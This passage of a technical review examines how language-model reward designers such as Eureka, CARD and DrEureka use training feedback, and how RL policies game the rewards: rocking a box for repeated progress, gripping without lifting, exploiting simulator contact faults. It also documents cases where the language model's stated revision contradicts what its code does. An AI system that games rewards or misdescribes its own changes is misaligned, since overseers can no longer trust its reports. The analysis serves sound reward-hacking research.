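(F of Eureka − F of sparse training) / |F of human reward − F of sparse training|,

where "sparse training" means training directly on the task score. A value of 1 means that Eureka improved on sparse training as much as the human-written reward did. Without the rest of the report, the average normalized score fell by 28.6%. The loss was greater on high-dimensional tasks, in which the robot has many joints and the policy must handle many variables.

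This result measures performance and does not show whether gaming rose or fell. Both versions of Eureka were scored with F, so a faster but unintended movement would have counted as an improvement in either. The fuller report may have helped the model remove exploits, or write rewards that exploited a narrow score more effectively.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear benefit from feedback on individual components, even in performance. It tested three systems on six robot-arm tasks and three fairly simple MuJoCo tasks. None of these tasks involved a humanoid or a many-fingered hand, the robots for which such feedback mattered most in Eureka, so both results may be right.

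### The drawer reward

For a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer, one Eureka reward reached a normalized score of 11.98, meaning that its gain over sparse training was almost 12 times the human reward's gain. The ratio is so large partly because the human reward gained little. Each attempt at this task scores either 0 or 1, so the average success rate cannot exceed 1, and the human reward's gain can have been at most 1/11.98, or about 8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues capped normalized scores at 3 when averaging over all tasks, because a few values like this one would have dominated the result.

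Ma and colleagues also compared the two rewards step by step. They calculated both rewards for each transition in a training run with the Eureka reward and found a correlation of −0.30, so steps that earned more from Eureka's code tended to earn less from the human code. They present such cases as evidence that Eureka can discover principles that run counter to human intuition.

Neither number shows how the arm opened the drawer. The code has two terms for bringing the gripper and its fingers to the handle, each worth at most 1 per step. A third term, e raised to 20 times the drawer's opening, is worth about 2,440 at the success threshold of 0.39. Once the drawer is moving, keeping hold of the handle adds very little reward by comparison. The task score would be the same whether the arm pulled the handle as intended or hooked a finger over the edge of the drawer and dragged it.

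A high correlation with the human reward wouldn't settle the question either. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, points out that a proxy can correlate strongly with the intended goal under one policy but stop doing so once training optimizes the proxy hard. BIRD's experiments used a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping to compare rewards. Rewards closer to the benchmark's own did not produce noticeably better scores, and the overall rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on the MuJoCo tasks. Five rounds of revision did not generally bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's either.

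### Rare failures in an average

A small share of episodes can go badly wrong while barely changing the average. Suppose one policy pushes the box in every episode, and two others push it in 98% of episodes and do something else in the other 2%.

| Policy | Success rate | Mean return | Mean length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pushes | 1.00 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Rocks in 2% of episodes | 0.98 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
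| Ejects the box in 2% of episodes | 1.00 | 50.1 | 39.8 |

Differences this small are easy to mistake for noise, and the ejections do not lower the success rate. Beside a person, though, a 2% ejection rate could make the policy unusable.

The minimum in Eureka's report is the lowest average during training, not the result of the worst episode, so it doesn't help reveal individual failures. For the robot hand, the minimum episode length is 7.07, the same as the value at the first snapshot. A small number of test episodes may contain no failures. If 2% of episodes fail, the probability that ten independent tests include no failures is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 150 tests.

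Some failures are rare only because they depend on the starting position. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. Most participants (83%) chose a reward whose best policy did the task when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% chose one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward worked with adjacent corners, but with opposite corners, where the walk was longer, its best policy was to stay near the water and go hungry. Averaging over all layouts would give this reward a moderate score and hide the fact that the failure is completely predictable from the layout.

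Booth and colleagues call a reward invalid if its best policy doesn't do the task. They attribute many of these errors to how participants thought about reward. Most ranked the states by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over an episode. One participant gave 0.3 for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to drink forever, which earned a return of up to 60 over a 200-step episode but a task score of zero. Comparing the return with the task score would have revealed the problem immediately.

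### One reward, several learning algorithms

Even an accurate success rate depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the grid, using different discount factors and learning rates, and found that the rankings of the rewards under different settings were almost unrelated. For instance, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07.

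Changing the algorithm could have an equally large effect. Agents trained on one reward accumulated an average task score of 232,055 over training with DDQN, but 107 with A2C, another common algorithm. Thirty further trials confirmed a significant difference.

The participants' choices showed a similar problem. Booth and colleagues counted a person's final reward as overfit if one of that person's earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess had overfit. The measure is broad, since a reward that suits two of the algorithms can still count as overfit because of the third, and all the evidence comes from one small grid. But some losses were severe, as when one participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted another that scored 1,031.

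Eureka's success rates all come from policies trained with PPO, using settings that people tuned for the benchmark's human-written rewards. When a candidate reward fails, its success rate does not show whether the reward code or the PPO settings caused the failure, and the language model can change only the code.

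## Curves of the separate reward components

Eureka also reports each reward component separately, because a success rate of zero does not show which line of the reward code is at fault. The separate values show the model which terms the training algorithm improved.

### From the code to the report

The reward code returns a dictionary that pairs each component's name with its value. The language model invents the names and chooses what to store under each one. For every component, the report then lists ten averages and the maximum, mean and minimum, as it does for the task score.

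These are some of the values from three published reports:

| Task | Name in the report | First | Second | Fifth | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid runs | `velocity_reward` | 1.05 | 6.33 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Humanoid runs | `posture_reward` | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Hand turns an object | `rotation_reward` | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Two hands pass an object | `dist_reward` | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
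| Two hands pass an object | `rot_reward` | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Three of the five curves are almost flat after the second snapshot, each for a different reason.

### Eureka's three rules for reading the curves

Below the numbers, the prompt gives the model three rules:

1. If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the entire reward function.
2. If a component's values are nearly identical throughout, the algorithm cannot optimize it as written. Consider changing its scale or temperature, rewriting it or discarding it.
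3. If a component is much larger than the others, re-scale it.

A temperature is a constant inside an exponential that controls how steeply the reward changes. Some of the published programs divide by it and others multiply by it, so raising it can weaken or strengthen a term.

All three rules concern whether training can use the reward. They don't detect whether the robot has learned to earn a component's reward without doing the task. A component that the robot exploits will usually pass the second rule, because its curve rises.

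The four policies from the box task would produce these values:

| Policy | Progress per step | Time penalty per step | Arrival per step | Progress per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: pushes | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.25 | 20 |
| B: kicks | 2.00 | −0.50 | 5.00 | 20 |
| C: rocks | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 150 |
| D: sinks its hand in | 0.67 | −0.50 | 1.67 | 20 |

The last column exposes C, which earns far more than the 20 that a direct delivery over 2 m allows. B and D earn exactly 20, so this check does not catch them.

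However, Eureka prints averages per step, which are lower for C (1.50) than for B (2.00), and nothing in the rules suggests multiplying them by the episode length.

For C, the second rule flags the wrong terms. The time penalty is fixed at −0.50 per step, so its curve is always flat. Discarding it would raise C's return to 150. The arrival bonus is flat at zero because the box never arrives, and discarding it would remove the only term that depends on finishing the task.

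The third rule could help by accident, but rocking would still add to the return. Progress is three times as large as the time penalty, so the model might halve the weight on progress. C's return would fall to 25 and A's to 40, which would put the push ahead. But each rocking cycle would still earn 1.5 from progress and lose only 1 to the time penalty, so rocking for 90 steps and then kicking would return 77.5, compared with 55 for kicking straight away. Rocking stops adding to the return only when the weight drops below about 3.3 per metre, and no rule about relative size would lead the model to that number.

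### The humanoid's posture term

Ma and colleagues print the code, the report and the model's reply for several revisions. The calculations in this and the next three cases are not in their paper.

The humanoid's first reward function included a component called `track_reward`, which was zero throughout training. The model discarded it, following the second rule. In the next version, the exponential speed component climbed from 1.05 to 204.21 while the torso-height component, `posture_reward`, stayed near 3.27. Because `posture_reward` hardly changed, the model concluded that posture had "little impact on the learning process".

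That value implies a torso height of about 1.2 m. Even the lowest average in the run, 3.02, implies 1.11 m, while a robot with its torso at 0.5 m would score 1.65. The curve may therefore be flat because the robot was already upright and had little left to gain. Early episodes lasted only about 32 steps, presumably because they ended when the robot fell, so the average included almost no time on the ground.

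The curve also can't show whether the term was keeping the robot upright. The robot might have stayed up without it, because falling ends the episode and stops the reward for speed. Training once without the term would test this. A low gait is possible, since one humanoid trained with human comments waddled with its torso near the ground.

In this case the mistaken diagnosis did little harm. The model kept the term but divided the height by 10 inside the exponential, and divided the speed by 5. At the heights and speeds implied by the last snapshot, an extra centimetre of height had added about 0.033 to the reward per step and now added 0.0011. An extra 0.1 m/s of speed had added about 20 and now added about 0.06. Both effects shrank, but the effect of speed shrank more, so the influence of height relative to speed grew by a factor of about 12.

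The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The revision also added a penalty for large actions, and the score measures only forward progress, so the increase does not show whether the posture change improved the gait.

### A penalty that spares the fastest spinning

A simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and its first reward had a single component for being close to the target. The component's average stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 from the second snapshot on, while the score rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Under the second rule, the component would count as one that training cannot optimize. A more likely explanation is that the simulator sets a new target after every success. A hand that reaches targets faster also gets new ones faster, so the object can spend as much of its time away from the target as before.

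The model judged the component "mostly adequate" and left it alone. It then added a penalty for turning the object too fast. For a turning speed w above 5, the code subtracts

exp(−10(w − 5)),

and below 5 it subtracts nothing. The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold, but 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5 and 0.00005 at 6. It therefore discourages a narrow band of speeds and leaves the fastest spinning almost free.

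The report on this code would not reveal the mistake. The penalty averages zero if the object never turns faster than 5 and almost zero if it always turns faster than 6, so a model that relies on the name `angular_velocity_penalty` would interpret both results as good behaviour.

The score nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43. It counts consecutive successes and does not measure how fast the object spins, so it could not have shown the fault. The increase may not have come from the penalty, because the new program was the best of up to 16, each trained only once. Ma and colleagues' illustration of how Eureka improves a reward uses the same form of penalty, with a threshold of 0.5 and a factor of 5. One unit above that threshold, the penalty is 0.007 before weighting.

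### A curve of something the code does not reward

In the third task, two hands pass an object from one palm to the other. This search started from a human-written reward,

exp(−0.2(50d + θ)),

where d is the object's distance from its goal position and θ is the angle, in radians, between its orientation and the goal orientation. The dictionary stores d as `dist_reward` and θ as `rot_reward`. Both are errors, so lower values are better, which is the opposite of what the names suggest.

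The angle stayed near 2.2 radians throughout. A completely random orientation is on average π/2 + 2/π, or about 2.21, radians from any fixed orientation, so the flat curve matches a policy with no control over rotation. The humanoid's curve was also flat, but it matched a robot that was already standing. The same advice applies to both curves under the second rule. A reference value, such as the score for random behaviour or perfect performance, would distinguish them.

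Here the model was right that training had not improved the rotation. It said it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone. The revised code rewards

exp(−12.5d) × exp(−0.1θ).

In the original, the factor on θ was 0.2 and the factor on d was 10, so the revision halved the sensitivity to rotation and increased the sensitivity to distance. Turning the object from 2.2 radians off to a perfect match raises the original reward by 55% and the new one by 25%.

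The success rate went from 0.33 to 0.64 anyway. Success requires only that the object be within 0.03 of its goal position, so a weaker rotation term may have helped. The task description doesn't ask for an orientation either, so ignoring it was not gaming. But a reader could easily take the result as support for the model's explanation, even though the code did the reverse of what the model described.

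The revised code also still stores θ as `rot_reward`, although the reward now uses exp(−0.1θ). If the object's orientation stays random, the next report will print 2.2 again, while the factor in the reward is about 0.8. A model that mistakes the printed number for the size of this factor might shrink it, even though it can never exceed 1.

### A component that pointed to the problem

The kettle task better shows the value of component curves. In the human-written reward, the bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket applied only when the fingers of both hands were close to their handles, and its average never rose above 0.12. The model identified the bonus as small and multiplied it by 5. It also increased the constant in the bonus and reduced the penalty for having the fingers away from the handles. The success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91.

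More specifically, the code and the curves together suggest that the bonus discouraged the robot from taking hold of both handles. The bonus applied only when the five finger distances of each hand summed to less than 0.7, and it equaled 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance from the spout to the bucket. It was negative when d exceeded 0.25, so the robot lost reward if it took hold of both handles while the spout was still farther away than that. From the second snapshot on, the left hand's sum averaged between 0.69 and 1.02, so that hand seems to have stayed mostly outside the limit.

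The model did not mention this, but its revision changed the bonus to 1 − 2d, which moved the break-even distance from 0.25 to 0.5. Several changes happened at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Still, the near-zero bonus led the model to the right part of the code, which the success rate alone could not have done.

### CARD's totals per episode

CARD, the system that ranks stored episodes, calls its version of these statistics process feedback. At regular intervals, it reports the average return, episode length and success rate, along with each component's total over an episode. Its prompt repeats Eureka's three rules. Totals make the rocking much easier to notice, because the report would show 150 for progress directly. They also make the time penalty's curve informative, since the total would rise from −50 to −20 as the robot learned to push.

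Sun and colleagues print a report on the cube-lifting task with the following averages:

| Quantity | Average per episode |
| --- | --- |
| Return | 48.52 |
| Episode length | 200 steps |
| Success rate | 0% |
| Distance to cube | −3.06 |
| Lifting | 0.00 |
| Large actions | −9.85 |
| Gripping | 77.25 |

The code gave 0.5 for each step on which the robot gripped the cube, so 77.25 corresponds to about 155 of the 200 steps. The robot earned nothing for lifting. The model correctly inferred that the robot had learned to grip, and warned that it might prefer gripping to lifting. The robot collected reward without succeeding at the task, and the component totals show which term that reward came from.

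The robot had a strong incentive to keep gripping the cube instead of lifting it to the goal height. Lifting it that high earned 1 per step, and one episode that CARD stored as a success lasted 104 steps. If success ends the episode, the robot would earn that 1 only about once, whereas gripping for the other 96 steps could earn it up to 48.

The return is supposed to be the sum of the four components, but the printed components add up to 64.34, which doesn't match the printed return. The averages may come from different sets of episodes, or one of the figures may be wrong.

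The revision again did not match the model's description. According to a comment in the new code, the lifting reward is now more significant than the gripping reward. But the code gives a reward of 2 per metre that the cube rises, so a cube lifted by the required 0.2 m receives about 0.4 per step. That is less than the 0.5 for gripping and the 1 that the old code gave at the goal height. Rewarding partial lifts may still have made lifting easier to discover, but this program then failed CARD's ranking test.

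On the door-unlocking task, the first program listed an `orientation_reward` but had no code to compute it. The model replaced this component with one for rotation, then removed that in the next revision because results had not improved. An empty component is easy to spot in a report because its value never changes.

Sun and colleagues also tested what each kind of feedback contributes by removing the process feedback, the records of single episodes and the ranking results one at a time. On the three Meta-World tasks they used (unlocking a door, opening a drawer and pressing a handle sideways), removing one kind could lower performance considerably.

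Removing the process feedback removes the success rate and return along with the components, so the test does not isolate the effect of the component curves. Like Eureka's test with the score alone, it also measures success rather than gaming.

The training curves average over five random seeds, but the reward programs also vary. On a grid task with a key and a locked door, Wang and colleagues found that the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards and only 0.3 between training runs. If CARD's test used a single series of revisions for each condition, chance variation in the reward code could account for much of the difference between conditions.

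### Component statistics in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems still use these statistics, often with nearly the same instructions. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a tree of reward programs, takes its feedback format from Eureka. Its prompt states that the task score reflects the agent's actual score or success rate, which Eureka's prompt leaves unclear. The advice on flat components is almost unchanged, and the advice on size now covers terms much smaller than the others as well as much larger ones. Neither piece of advice would direct the model to a term that the robot collects repeatedly.

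Two prompts put limits on the reward. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for teams of robots, requires the reward code to keep the total reward between 0 and 1 and to return it with its components and the highest possible reward. Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-5 as a baseline for their video-based system, and their prompt asked the model to scale each component to between 0 and 1 before weighting it. These limits make printed values easier to interpret, but a limit on each step does not prevent repetition. The rocking robot could collect a small reward within the limit 50 times. The report would need to include a limit for the whole episode, such as 20 for progress, to expose this repetition.

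*MLREF* has the language model compare two rounds. The model examines the trend of each reward module, lists how the two sets of modules differ, and attributes the change in performance to particular differences. It is not allowed to propose new code during this step, which keeps diagnosis separate from repair. The comparison could show things that a single report doesn't, such as whether the humanoid stays upright without its posture term. It is less reliable when several modules change at once. If a kick sets a new best score, the model will look for the successful design patterns behind it and reinforce them.

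Wang and colleagues named the failures in the feedback. If the average return exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2, their program warns the model that the agent may be accumulating reward without completing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the extra reward may be too weak. The first warning would apply to C, while Eureka's rules would only tell the model to rewrite everything.

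Most of the experiments used small grid worlds, in which an agent might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On one of these tasks, success rose from 2.3% without any extra reward to 97.6% with up to three rounds of revision. Results were much worse when the model received only the metrics, without the descriptions of possible failures. But a fixed list of failure types recovered much of the gain, so the descriptions may help mainly by telling the model what to look for.

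A stricter test supports this. Wang and colleagues gave three language models, including Claude Opus 5, the same list of failures and description of the environment for the first attempt as for the revisions. None of the six differences between first attempts and revisions, one for each model on each of two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A warning against repeatable rewards may therefore be as useful before the first program as after it.

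Running tasks also trigger false warnings because they have no yes-or-no test of success. A robot that runs well can have a high return and an apparent success rate of zero. Wang and colleagues replaced the check with one based on the trend of the return, which removed this source of false alarms but did not reliably improve the results.

### Behaviour without a curve

In all of these systems, the model that writes the reward also determines what the report measures. If it misinterprets a quantity when writing a term, the report plots that term under a name that suggests it is correct, as with the penalty for fast spinning. If it stores the wrong variable, as in the passing task, the next revision is based on a curve of that variable instead of the intended component.

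The box code has terms for progress, time and arrival, so its report has curves only for those three. These curves cannot show that B's box moved without the hands or that D's hand sank into the box. B's high progress per step is a clue, but an efficient push would also raise that curve.

The dictionary could include measurements that earn no reward. This is technically possible, since the code for the passing task stores an angle that is not the term it rewards. The box program could store the share of steps on which a hand touches the box, without adding it to the total reward. Training would then not directly raise that number, and it would be low if the box were kicked. But the environment would have to supply contact data, and the model would have to predict kicking without having seen an example. Eureka prompts the model only for the components of the reward.

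*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) describes the same problem for a four-legged robot that should trot. The robot might earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. The component curves don't show the dragging separately unless some reward term depends on the hind legs or the rhythm of the steps.

Their experiments included Eureka and CARD, both with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on several gaits. The scores below come from the simulator's state and do not depend on the generated reward code. They are comparable within a row but not between rows.

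| Requested movement | Eureka | CARD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot trots | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| Four-legged robot paces | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Four-legged robot canters | 0.8% | 19.1% |
| Ant-shaped robot crawls sideways like a crab | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Ant-shaped robot creeps like a spider | 1.0% | 12.6% |

Both systems report component values to the model, and both did well on the trot and the pace but poorly on the other three gaits. Text2Reward, which does not use component curves, reached 67.8% on the canter and 65.2% on the crab crawl, so those two gaits were learnable. The table shows that having the curves was not enough to produce the requested gait, but it does not isolate their effect. The systems also differ in how many programs they try and how they choose among them, and a robot that falls loses points on the canter whatever its rhythm.

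## State records of single episodes and faults of the simulator

Component curves average over many episodes, so they lose the order of events within each one. A state record keeps that order by listing values from successive moments of one episode, such as positions, contacts, forces and rewards. A program turns these values into text for the language model.

### The rocking in a state record

In the box task, policy C moves the box 0.3 m forward and then 0.3 m back. What its record shows depends on which steps the program prints:

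| Steps printed | Distance to the mark (m) | Progress reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 1.7, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0 … | 3, 0, 3, 0 … |
| 1, 11, 21, 31 … | 1.7 every time | 3 every time |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 … | 2.0 every time | 0 every time |
| 1, 12, 23, 34 … | 1.7, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0 … | 3, 0, 3, 0 … |

The first row shows the exploit, in which the robot keeps earning reward for the same 0.3 m. An average progress of 1.5 per step would not reveal it, because a box that moves steadily towards the mark could produce the same average.

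Sampling can hide the pattern again. In the second row the rewards look like steady progress, and only the unchanging distance shows that they are not. In the third row the robot seems idle, although its return is too high for an idle robot. Sampling every 11 steps instead of every 10 makes the alternation visible again. Real movements are less regular than this, but gaits and shaking hands also repeat, so it is safer to include a short run of consecutive steps than to rely on a fixed interval alone.

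The kick also shows up if the record includes the positions of the hands and the box, because the distance between the hands and the box grows while the box is still moving. The instruction includes the words "with its hands", so the model has a basis for judging this wrong.

### CARD's highest and lowest returns

After each training run, CARD collects 100 episodes and selects the ones with the highest and lowest return. It prints the return and ten points from each, which is about one point every 20 steps in a 200-step episode. Sun and colleagues print only some of the steps because a robot's state may barely change from one step to the next, and they treat the interval between points as a setting to tune.

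Selecting by return is a good way to find rare gaming. If a policy that normally pushes the box kicks it in 2% of episodes, there is an 87% chance that 100 episodes include at least one kick. The kick has the higher return, so CARD would select it. The same holds for rare rocking or a rare ejection.

Selecting a best and a worst episode works less well when the whole policy games the reward. In the cube-lifting example, where the robot learned to grip without lifting, the two selected episodes had returns of 95.4 and 84.7. Gripping earned 0.5 per step, and the penalties could only lower the return. If neither episode earned anything for lifting, the robot gripped the cube for at least 191 of the 200 steps in one and 170 in the other, so the "best" and "worst" episodes showed the same behaviour.

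CARD's method also calls for state observations, but the lines printed in this example contain only the reward and its components, so a kick would be hard to recognize in them.

The values can also be out of date. When the revised cube-lifting code failed the ranking test, CARD printed the first step of two stored episodes. All the values match those in the earlier report, including −0.07 for distance, although the revised code penalized distance four times as heavily. The printed example may contain a copying error, but if CARD did send these lines, the model was reading rewards from code it had already replaced.

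### Auto MC-Reward's analyser

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which trained agents to play Minecraft, used a separate prompt to interpret the records. GPT-4 wrote the reward code, reviewed it before training and, as the "Trajectory Analyzer", looked for the causes of failed episodes. The analyser's prompt did not include the reward code, and the prompt for revising the code included the analyser's advice but not the records.

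The analyser received ten failed episodes, cut to their last 32 steps. The records listed actions, rewards, positions, viewing angles, the nearest visible blocks and whether the agent died. The reward had the fixed form

R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 sgn(dense),

where "sparse" covers reaching the goal or dying and "dense" covers everything in between. GPT-4 could choose the sign of each part but not its size.

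In one task, the agent had to find a diamond underground. Li and colleagues describe three revisions:

1. The agent moved back and forth to collect a reward for moving, much like policy C. The new code rewarded it for reaching places it had not visited.
2. The agent died in lava. The new code penalized it for having lava in view.
3. The agent looked up or down so that the lava left its view, and stopped exploring effectively. The new code restricted the vertical viewing angle, and the agent learned to turn left or right and continue.

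The repair of an earlier failure created the second exploit, because the penalty depended on seeing lava rather than on being near it. In the published code, lava in view contributes −1 to the dense part and a forbidden viewing angle contributes −2. Only the sign counts, so either one alone lowers the reward by 0.1, and looking up no longer avoids the penalty.

The analyser could catch this because the record included viewing angles. A log of only the nearby blocks would have shown the lava disappearing, which was the penalty's intended effect.

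Adding the analyser raised the success rate from 40.5% to 45.2% and the rate of escaping lava from 40.7% to 70.0%. The agent already succeeded 38.9% of the time before any reinforcement learning, because it had first learned to imitate recorded play. The comparison does not separate the effect of the records from the effect of another chance to revise the code.

### What 32 steps leave out

Breaking one block in Minecraft typically takes 60 steps, so 32 steps is about half the time needed. An episode in the diamond task can last 60,000 steps.

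Li and colleagues print two of the records. In one, the agent dies in lava. It sinks about 0.04 m per step from the first lines, so it had probably entered the lava before the record began. The record therefore omits the approach, when a different action could have saved the agent. In the other, the agent is in full health. It hits a stone, looks up, walks about a metre and starts hitting again, and nothing in the record explains why it never found a diamond. The analyser's reply discussed only the lava. The list of rewards was empty in both records, so the analyser could not compare the agent's movements with the rewards they earned.

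Li and colleagues attribute the cut to the model's limited context length (the amount of text it can read at once) and note that the cut makes long failures, such as circling around lava, harder to analyze. A longer context would help, but someone would still have to choose what to print, because position and viewing direction alone take five numbers per step, or 300,000 for a full episode. A record could combine a few widely spaced steps from the whole episode with every step near its end.

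The analyser also receives no successful episodes, so in the box task its input would include the rocking but not the kick or the ejected box.

A reward function can allow gaming that does not appear in any record. The published reward for approaching a cow adds 1 to the dense part for any change of position. With no cow in view, an agent that paces back and forth receives 0.1 per step, or about 200 over 2,000 steps. Reaching a cow gives 1.1 once and presumably ends the episode. Even with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, pacing for a full episode gives a discounted return of almost 10.

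Yet the trained agents reached a cow in 56.3% of episodes, compared with 22.4% for the imitation-trained agent. Training lasted only 256,000 steps, or 128 full episodes, and penalized the agents for moving too far from the imitation-trained policy. Either the short training or the penalty may have kept them from exploiting the loophole, and longer training might produce a different result.

### A fault that looks like a push

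Policy D, which makes the simulator eject the box, is harder to find in a state record. Suppose the hand keeps up with the box after the ejection, the box weighs 5 kg, each step lasts 0.05 s and the robot can push with at most 100 N. The full record around the ejection could look like this:

| Step | Distance to the mark (m) | Hand touches box? | Overlap (m) | Contact force (N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
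| 9 | 2.00 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.00 | yes | 0.03 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.90 | yes | 0 | 205 |
| 12 | 1.80 | yes | 0 | 5 |
| 13 | 1.70 | yes | 0 | 5 |

The values in the first three columns could come from an ordinary push, so the exploit shows only in the last two, which a designer has to think to log.

A careful reader could still calculate the force from the positions. The box goes from rest to 0.1 m per step, or 2 m/s, within a single step. That requires a net force of

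F = mΔv/Δt = 5 × 2 / 0.05 = 200 N,

twice what the robot can supply. The calculation needs every step, though. If the record contains only steps 9, 12 and 15, the distances are 2.00, 1.80 and 1.50 m. A push with a net force of 67 N for three steps produces the same numbers.

The overlap lasts one step, so a sampled record will probably miss it even if the program logs overlap. Printing the largest overlap and the largest force from the whole episode avoids this and adds only two numbers.

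### A safety instruction tested on a real robot

A simulator can also let motors work harder than real ones safely could. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can often get a higher simulation score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka's search therefore tends to favour reward code without safety terms, such as a penalty on torque (the turning force of a motor).

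DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the task description, telling GPT-4 to include reward terms for stability and smoothness. A penalty added after the search would be simpler, but it can make a robot overly cautious if it is too large. DrEureka otherwise keeps Eureka's search, including the selection of the candidate with the highest simulated score.

The method also uses domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one setting. Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to walk along a 5 m track at 2 m/s.

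| Reward code | Physics during training | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Same as above | GPT-4 chose ranges within tested limits | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Same as above | GPT-4 chose ranges without tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Same as above | full tested ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
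| Written by people | ranges chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the safety instruction. Without it, the policy did not walk at all on the real robot. But each row uses a single reward function, so some of the difference may be luck.

The third row is an average over 16 sets of ranges. The best set reached 1.83 m/s, but Ma and colleagues identified it only after testing all 16 on the robot. They could not rank the policies in simulation because each had trained under different physics.

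This work supports only the claim that the policy worked better on a real robot, though Lee and colleagues cite it as showing that safety prompts make rewards harder to hack. We cannot tell from a speed of zero whether the Eureka policy relied on unrealistic motor effort or lost its balance.

The middle rows show why a failed real test is hard to interpret. The same reward code produced speeds from 0.09 to 1.66 m/s, depending on the physics used in training. In the 0.09 row, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many set off the motors' power protection. A language model that received only this result might add torque penalties to reward code that already worked.

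More detailed measurements can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in speed alone. Policies trained on the full tested ranges reached a respectable 1.43 m/s, but hip-torque readings confirmed that they were overexerting the real robot.

### Altered physics and real results as feedback

To find the tested limits, DrEureka runs the policy in simulations that change one physical parameter at a time and leave the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a success criterion become the limits for that parameter. GPT-4 uses these limits to choose the randomization ranges, but not to revise the reward code.

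The published limits for friction run from 0 to 10, but no real robot can walk on a floor without friction. The simulator may combine this setting with a separate friction value for the floor, or the success criterion may be too loose. If neither is true, the policy is exploiting a fault in the simulator, and a report that it succeeded at zero friction would give the model a reason to suspect one.

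Changing friction or mass can also make a policy fail even if it doesn't exploit the simulator. For example, a robot that learned to push a box on carpet may fail on ice. It makes more sense to look for simulator exploits by changing numerical settings, such as the length of the simulator's internal time step, while keeping the robot's commands at the same rate. A good push should barely change. Policy D may fail with shorter internal steps, because the hand has less time to sink into the box before the simulator reacts. The 13 parameters in DrEureka's published prompt include friction, mass and motor strength, but not the internal time step.

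Ma and colleagues compared their method, DrEureka, with two numerical search methods that learn from real trials. Both repeatedly train a policy, test it on the robot and adjust the randomization ranges. When they started from the tested limits, their policies reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s. The searches took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka, and testing unfinished policies can be dangerous. The search methods, not a language model, received the feedback, and they used it to change the simulator's physics instead of the reward. Lee and colleagues report that Nahrendra and colleagues (2026) extended Eureka with real-world experiments.

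Real tests also provide fewer measurements than a simulator. In DrEureka's second task, a robot hand turned a cube, and the policy received only current and past joint angles, not the cube's position. A reward-writing model would need data from cameras or other sensors to determine what happened to the cube. Detecting a kick on a real robot would likewise require a record of where the hands and the box were.

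## Rollout videos judged by a vision-language model

A state record contains only what someone chose to log, but a video shows a kick or a crouched posture even if no variable describes either. A video judge is a vision-language model that reads frames from a rollout and produces scores, descriptions or comparisons. The model that revises the reward code can then use these as feedback.

### The Reward Design Agent, step by step

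In the Reward Design Agent (RDA), built by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 both writes the reward code and judges the videos.

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene, and divides the task into subtasks. The prompt suggests about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes several candidates. Each has components for the subtasks and a large bonus for success.
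3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate, and the simulator films three rollouts of each policy.
4. For every rollout, GPT-5 receives 20 images, the reward code and the values of the reward components at numbered steps. It describes what the robot does in each subtask, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
5. The system averages the scores over subtasks and rollouts, and GPT-5 summarizes the failures that recur. The candidate with the highest average goes forward.
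6. GPT-5 may reword one subtask. It then writes new candidates based on the winning code and the summary.

The first two steps happen once. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for five rounds, with four candidates per round for a robot arm and eight for a humanoid. A humanoid search includes 120 judged rollouts and takes 240 to 360 GPU hours.

Twenty images from a full 500-step humanoid episode is one image every 25 steps, so a fast kick could fall between two of them. The revision prompt contains the written summary but no images, so the language model revising the reward can't recover anything the judge left out.

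In the box task, a judge might score the four policies like this:

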